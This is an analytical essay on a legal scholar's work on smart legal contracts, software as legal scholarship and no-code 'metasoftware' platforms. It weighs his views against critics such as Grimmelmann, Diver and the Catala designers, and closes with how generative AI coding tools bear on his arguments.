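Shadab wanted to automate bank loans as well as derivatives. In 2014, he described to the committee a loan managed by software, which would deduct each payment from the borrower's account and change the interest rate as the borrower's finances changed. If the borrower broke a financial condition of the loan, the software could require full repayment at once. Neither side would have to watch the contract or report a breach.

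Clause, which launched in 2016, applied a similar idea to business agreements in general. It raised $5.5 million in funding in 2019. DocuSign, best known for electronic signatures, announced in May 2021 that it was buying Clause and completed the purchase by June 1. The two businesses fit together well because Clause's software helped people carry out the terms of contracts after signing them. Neither the funding nor the sale is good evidence of how many companies used the software.

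According to Stanford Law School's profile, Shadab co-founded Clause, while reporters covering the sale named Peter Hunn. Both accounts can be true, because reporters often mention only one of a company's founders. The profile, probably a copy of Shadab's speaker biography, does not give his duties or the dates of his involvement. In the autumn of 2019, the year of the funding round, he was teaching at New York Law School and helping to run one of its centers, so Clause was probably not his full-time job by then. Calling him a co-founder is reasonable, but there is no good basis for crediting him with the software's design or the sale.

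### How a smart legal contract works

Clause made software for smart legal contracts, which are binding agreements in ordinary language with some terms also written as code that acts on live data. The older term "smart contract" often means something narrower. Quintenz, in *Remarks of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz at the 38th Annual GITEX*, defined it as computer code that contains all the terms and enforces itself. The CFTC's technology office, LabCFTC (2018), likewise stressed that a smart contract can make payments without further action by the parties. A smart legal contract keeps the written agreement, and its drafters can choose which clauses to automate. It also doesn't need a blockchain, because an ordinary server can run the code if both sides trust whoever operates it.

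Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for a service that hosts its website. The provider promises that the site will be available 99.9 percent of the time over 30 days, and that it will refund 5 percent of the fee if it is not. The parties first agree on the text of the clause. They then identify the values the software needs, which are the length of the period, the promised uptime, the fee and the size of the refund. They also choose a monitoring service to supply the data.

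Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the promise allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, or 0.1 percent. At the end of the period, the monitoring service sends the software its total. The coded rule compares the total with 43.2 and does nothing if it is lower. If the service measured 120 minutes of downtime, the site was available only about 99.7 percent of the time, so the rule calculates 5 percent of $10,000 and signals the billing system to take $500 off the next invoice.

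Without the software, someone at the company would have to notice the outages, find the contract, work out the credit and ask for it. Many customers would not bother for $500. Automation is most useful for small, frequent obligations like this one, which are easy to calculate but take a lot of effort to claim relative to the amount owed.

The code can't settle a dispute about whether 120 is the right number. The monitoring service may have lost its own connection, or the site may have been available in New York but not in London. The site may also have loaded so slowly that customers gave up, which the company would call downtime and the provider might not. The parties can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on what to measure and from where, but they are unlikely to foresee every fault.

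Excuses cause a similar problem. Suppose the contract doesn't count scheduled maintenance as downtime, and the provider says that 80 of the 120 minutes were maintenance. The remaining 40 minutes are within the limit, so the provider owes the company nothing. Software can check whether the provider announced the work in time, but an exception for events beyond the provider's reasonable control is much harder to automate. If a cyberattack caused the outage, someone has to judge whether the provider should have prevented it. The software can apply that person's decision, but it cannot simply calculate the decision from the number of minutes.

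A sensible contract would therefore let either side object before the credit becomes final, and specify whether the text or the code prevails if they conflict. Shadab made a similar point in 2014, when he told the committee that full automation was not always best because it binds people in advance in situations they may not have foreseen, and that software companies often kept manual overrides for this reason. The parties can correct a mistaken $500 credit on the next invoice, but a mistaken demand for immediate repayment of a loan could bankrupt the borrower before anyone corrected it. A lender who investigated the breach first might have chosen to wait.

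## Two articles on software and law

While he was introducing law students to no-code tools, Shadab wrote two articles about building software. In "Software is Scholarship" (2020), he argued that an application can be a work of scholarship and that law is especially well suited to the form. "Metasoftware" (2022) is about the tools used to build such applications.

### How software can count as scholarship

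Shadab wrote the first article for the humanities and social sciences in general, with law as his main example. He counted software as scholarship if it puts research into practice, helps scholars do research or communicates scholarly ideas. Designers put research into practice when they base an interface on the psychology of perception. The Folger Shakespeare data service helps scholars do research by letting their software search all of Shakespeare's works. His example of communication was an online book chapter about the philosopher David Hume. Readers can click on the word "natural" in one of its charts to see more data on how Hume used the word.

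Putting research into practice is too broad a test, because an aspirin tablet puts chemical research into practice and nobody calls it a work of chemistry. Shadab focused on communication, where his case is stronger, and named four methods.

He called one "app-ified argumentation", in which an interface presents a theory. A reader might choose a counterargument from a menu and see the author's answer. An interactive toolkit gathers the material of a qualitative study in one place. His model was Vermont Law School's Farmers Market Legal Toolkit, which offers case studies and guidance on business structures, common risks and accepting federal food benefits. Data visualizations let readers explore figures, as in an online map of citations between Supreme Court opinions. "Policy tech" uses software to press for political change, and his examples included Countable, a platform that explains policy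 developments with interactive graphics.

### Law as computation

Shadab thought law was well suited to software because the core of legal reasoning is deductive. A lawyer applies a rule to the facts of a case and reaches a conclusion. In computing terms, the facts are inputs, the rule is an expression that evaluates them, and the conclusion is the output.

The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind New York's law on sales, has a rule that fits this pattern. A contract to sell goods for $500 or more is generally unenforceable without written evidence. To apply the rule, a program needs as input whether the contract is for goods, what the price is and whether anything is in writing. If a buyer orders $800 of furniture by telephone and nobody writes anything down, the program returns "unenforceable".

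Supplying the inputs can be the hard part, as with the downtime figures in a smart legal contract. For example, if a company buys a machine with two years of maintenance and training, a court may have to decide whether the contract is mainly for goods or services.

Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, describe the same difficulty in a well-known experiment from 1986. Researchers turned part of the British Nationality Act into if-then statements so that a computer could use facts such as a person's length of stay to work out whether they qualified for citizenship. But the act also refers to "good character", which officials may interpret differently and whose meaning can change as courts decide new cases. Chau and Livermore conclude that this kind of work has produced useful tools, including tax preparation software and a system for checking Korean building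 permits, but has not yet achieved its most ambitious goals.

### The purchase order application

Shadab built one of his legal examples himself with Voiceflow, a tool for building voice applications from visual elements. The application asks a user questions aloud and drafts a purchase order, a document in which a buyer orders goods on stated terms.

Suppose a shop wants to order 200 desk lamps. The application asks which law should govern the order, and the user answers "New York" or "international". It also collects an order number, the buyer's name, the goods and the quantity, which the Uniform Commercial Code generally requires. Voiceflow sends the answers to a Google spreadsheet. When the new entry appears, Zapier, a service that connects applications, copies the answers into a Google Docs template. The New York template contains New York legal language, while the international one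 names the United Nations convention on international sales of goods as the governing law.

The only legal logic in the program is the choice between two templates, which Shadab described as a simple form of computational law. The program relies on the user to decide which law applies, and the user could easily get it wrong. The convention automatically covers most sales between businesses in different member countries, including the United States. American courts have generally held that a clause choosing a state's law does not exclude the convention, because a federal treaty is part of that state's law. If the shop is in New York, the lamps come from a French company and the user says "New York", the convention may still apply unless the template expressly excludes it.

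A better version would include a question about where each company is based. This supports Shadab's claim that programming can make legal analysis more thorough, because anyone who has to write down every question in the software has a good chance of noticing that one is missing.

### Does software communicate better?

Shadab also made a much bigger claim, that software is superior to articles and books for communicating scholarly ideas. He argued, plausibly, that an application can respond to what a reader wants to know, show live data and include as many charts as the author likes. But he offered no measurements to support the claim. A simple way to test it would be to give one group of readers an article and another group an application with the same argument, then compare what they understood and remembered.

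He acknowledged that his legal examples were not fully developed works of scholarship. The farmers market toolkit, for instance, has no scholarly argument, and he listed what an author would have to add. His own article is conventional prose with footnotes, although the journal that published it, the Computational Law Report, also accepts software projects.

The Supreme Court map shows that a graphic can be more persuasive than its evidence warrants. It displays marijuana cases in which Antonin Scalia, a conservative justice, sided with the liberal justices. It centers on two of his opinions, one about police who aimed a heat sensor at a house and one about a drug-sniffing dog on a porch. Shadab accepted its creators' description of Scalia as a liberal on the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. But a map of cases in which Scalia sided with the liberals cannot show how often he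 did so. He also wrote the 1995 opinion that let schools test student athletes for drugs at random. An article could mislead in the same way, but its author would normally have to justify the choice of cases.

Software also needs more upkeep than an article does. The purchase order application depends on Voiceflow, Zapier and two Google products, and could stop working if any of them changed. An article from 1945 that Shadab cited on law and technology needs no maintenance.

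### Grimmelmann's response and the problem of exceptions

James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who had commented on Shadab's article, took up its call for legal scholars to build software two years later. In *Programming Languages and Law*, Grimmelmann (2022) wrote that Shadab wanted scholars to improve their research by learning to code, which isn't quite right, since Shadab had said that visual tools made coding unnecessary. Grimmelmann also credited Paul Ohm, who had made a similar proposal more than a decade earlier. As Shadab noted, Ohm's 2009 article was itself a working program.

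Grimmelmann thought that lawyers could learn most from the theory of programming languages, which studies how languages express ideas and what programs mean. One of his examples, Orlando, is a programming language for gifts of property that take effect in stages. It fits Shadab's idea of app-ified argumentation better than anything in Shadab's own article. If an owner leaves land to Alice for life, then to Bob as long as he does not marry, the software works out what Alice, Bob and the original owner each hold, and updates the result when Alice dies or Bob marries. Grimmelmann regards the language's design as a scholarly claim about how this area of law is structured. A scholar who disagrees can propose a different rule and compare the results.

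Exceptions are harder to program than Shadab's account of inputs and outputs suggests. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding a fact can never overturn a conclusion. But legal conclusions are often defeasible, meaning that they hold until someone shows that an exception applies. The $800 telephone order is unenforceable on the facts so far. If it turns out that the supplier had already begun making the furniture to the buyer's unusual design, an exception may make the contract enforceable.

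In a monotonic language, the programmer has to build the exception into the original rule, so that the order is unenforceable only if the goods are not custom-made. Each additional exception, such as when the buyer admits in court that there was a contract, makes the rule longer. Grimmelmann gives Prolog, a language long popular with researchers in this field, as an example. Prolog's purely logical core has this problem, but the full language can also treat a statement it cannot prove as false, which makes some exceptions easier to write.

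Researchers have built new languages to deal with this. In Catala, a programmer can write a general rule and its exceptions separately, as statutes often do, and the language applies an exception when its conditions are met. PROLEG lets a conclusion stand by default when there is no evidence either way, which suits questions about the burden of proof.

Merigoux and colleagues (2021) disagree with Shadab about who should do the programming. In *Catala*, they want a lawyer to sit with a programmer and check the code against the statute, rather than write the code alone, because they think reliable, maintainable software requires engineering expertise. Shadab thought one scholar alone could now build software faster and more cheaply than a team of experienced coders once could. He may be right about a prototype like his purchase order application, but a tax authority needs software that handles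 every taxpayer's case and that other people can update for decades.

Work on tax law also supplies the evidence that Shadab lacked for saying that programming makes legal analysis more precise. Grimmelmann wrote in a 2024 post on his blog, The Laboratorium, that the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had shown how coding a section of a statute can reveal drafting mistakes. One ambiguity she identified concerns mortgage interest. The tax code limited "acquisition indebtedness", the debt used to buy a home, to $1 million, and defined "home equity indebtedness" partly by reference to it. It was unclear whether the limit was part of the definition of acquisition indebtedness, which a drafter using formal logic would have to decide. Under the rules that applied before 2018, the answer mattered to someone who borrowed $1.1 million to buy a house. If the limit was part of the definition, the last $100,000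 could count as home equity debt, and the interest on it was deductible. If not, the whole loan was acquisition debt, and the interest on the last $100,000 was not deductible.

### A critique of code-driven law

In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver objects to the idea that law would work better if it were more like code. He argues that the openness of ordinary language is essential to law because it lets people dispute what a rule should mean in their circumstances and lets a court decide. In his view, any rule can become code, so the important questions are who chooses the interpretation and whom it affects.

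Diver is mainly concerned with governments that write their rules as code, but he also discusses software that gives legal advice. People who cannot afford a lawyer may rely on it without realizing that its answer is only one reading of the law, or that they could challenge it. He sees benefits in using software to find contradictions in a draft statute, as long as the final law remains in ordinary language.

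Shadab's article contains a partial reply. He called only the core of legal reasoning deductive, and wrote that it also uses analogy and policy arguments and that some rules require a court to weigh several factors. He can therefore accept that a program should stop when it reaches a question of judgment. He also wanted scholarly software to express its author's theory of the law. Readers who understand an application as one scholar's argument can disagree with it as they would with an article.

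This reply works for scholarship but not for all the uses Shadab had in mind. He also suggested that a toolkit could take a user's facts and advise whether an activity is legal. A farmer using it wants to know the law rather than the author's theory. Diver's criticism applies fully to that use, unless the toolkit flags uncertain answers and indicates when to consult a lawyer. Analogy and policy also matter most in disputed cases, so conceding that they fall outside the deductive core weakens Shadab's description of law as "inherently computational".

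### Metasoftware

In *Metasoftware*, Shadab (2022) turned from applications to the platforms used to make them. He coined the word for software that gives users a blank slate for building other software. He contrasted it with "functional" software, such as email, word processors and video games, which is built for a set purpose.

A platform is metasoftware to the extent that it meets three conditions:

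- Users can build an interface, set up the logic of a workflow and work with a database.
- The platform can connect to outside data and software.
- Users can store and run what they build independently of the platform.

In an earlier version of the abstract for *Metasoftware*, Shadab (2021) described the purest form of metasoftware as one that can build anything current technology allows and does not bind the user to any vendor. He thought it could produce four main kinds of legal technology: legal research, managing clients' matters, contract automation and applications of artificial intelligence.

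Shadab compared platforms from the big cloud companies, standalone no-code platforms and open-source visual tools, and argued that lawyers should consider their trade-offs. Microsoft's Power Apps, for example, is convenient for a law firm that already keeps its email and documents with Microsoft, but it makes the firm more dependent on one supplier. A standalone platform such as Bubble is less tied to a larger family of products, though the firm still depends on a vendor. A firm can run an open-source tool entirely on its own servers, but someone then has to install, secure and update it, which brings back some of the technical work that no-code tools are supposed to remove.

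Bubble, which Shadab used as his main example in 2020 and taught students with, only partly meets his own definition of metasoftware. It lets users build interfaces, workflows and databases, and it can connect to outside services, but it does much worse on independence. In *4 New Apps for Lawyers, Built With No Code*, a post on the company's blog, Straschnov (2020) described Bubble as a visual editor combined with cloud hosting. Users have traditionally been able to export their data but not a working copy of the application to run elsewhere. If Bubble closed or raised its prices sharply, a law firm would have to rebuild its software on another platform.

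Straschnov's post also reports the results of the hack-a-thon that New York Law School had planned for March 2020. The winner, Jennifer Frank, received $1,000 for a prototype that lets lawyers and clients share documents and messages. Another finalist, Maria Paulina Samson, built a tool for finding state privacy laws and called Bubble intuitive for someone non-technical. Bubble sponsored the contest, so its account is naturally favorable. Even so, Frank said that she had worked "hundreds of hours with Bubble", which is hard to square with Shadab's view that building software takes minimal training. Students could avoid writing code, but they still had to learn how to design an application. (The post already calls Shadab director of the Innovation Center, so he probably took over between February and August 2020.)

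Shadab described metasoftware as a previously unrecognized category. That seems overstated, because computer scientists had spent decades studying tools for non-programmers. His most useful addition is the independence condition, especially for lawyers, who have to keep clients' information confidential and may need their records long after a software company goes out of business.

### Generative AI and the case for no-code tools

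A limited search under Shadab's name found nothing he has published or said about generative AI since 2022, so his views on it are unknown. The 2021 abstract, which predates ChatGPT, mentions artificial intelligence only as something people could build into legal software.

AI has nevertheless changed the choice he described. In 2020 a scholar who wanted an application could learn to code, hire a programmer or use a visual tool. By 2026 the scholar could also describe it in ordinary English and have an AI system write the code. This strengthens Shadab's prediction that people without technical training would build sophisticated software, but it weakens his argument that visual tools are the way to do it. He favored them because learning a programming language's syntax is slow and has little to do with a scholar's subject. A scholar who uses an AI system does not have to learn the syntax or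 arrange visual elements.

AI coding tools also fit his definition of metasoftware well. None of the three conditions requires a visual editor. An AI system can write an interface, a workflow and a database, and connect them to outside services. It does better than Bubble on independence, because it produces ordinary code that the user can run on almost any server.

The best remaining argument for visual tools is that they make software easier to check. In Shadab's purchase order application, a lawyer who cannot read code can follow the diagram from the answer "New York" to the New York template. If an AI system wrote the same application as several hundred lines of code, the lawyer would have to test it with sample orders, including one from a French supplier. The AI system might well include a question about the supplier's country, but it might also make a legal choice that the lawyer never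 notices. Bubble now promotes tools that combine AI generation with direct visual control, which would let a lawyer describe an application and then inspect its logic. This is closer to the job Catala's designers had in mind for lawyers, checking someone else's code against the law.
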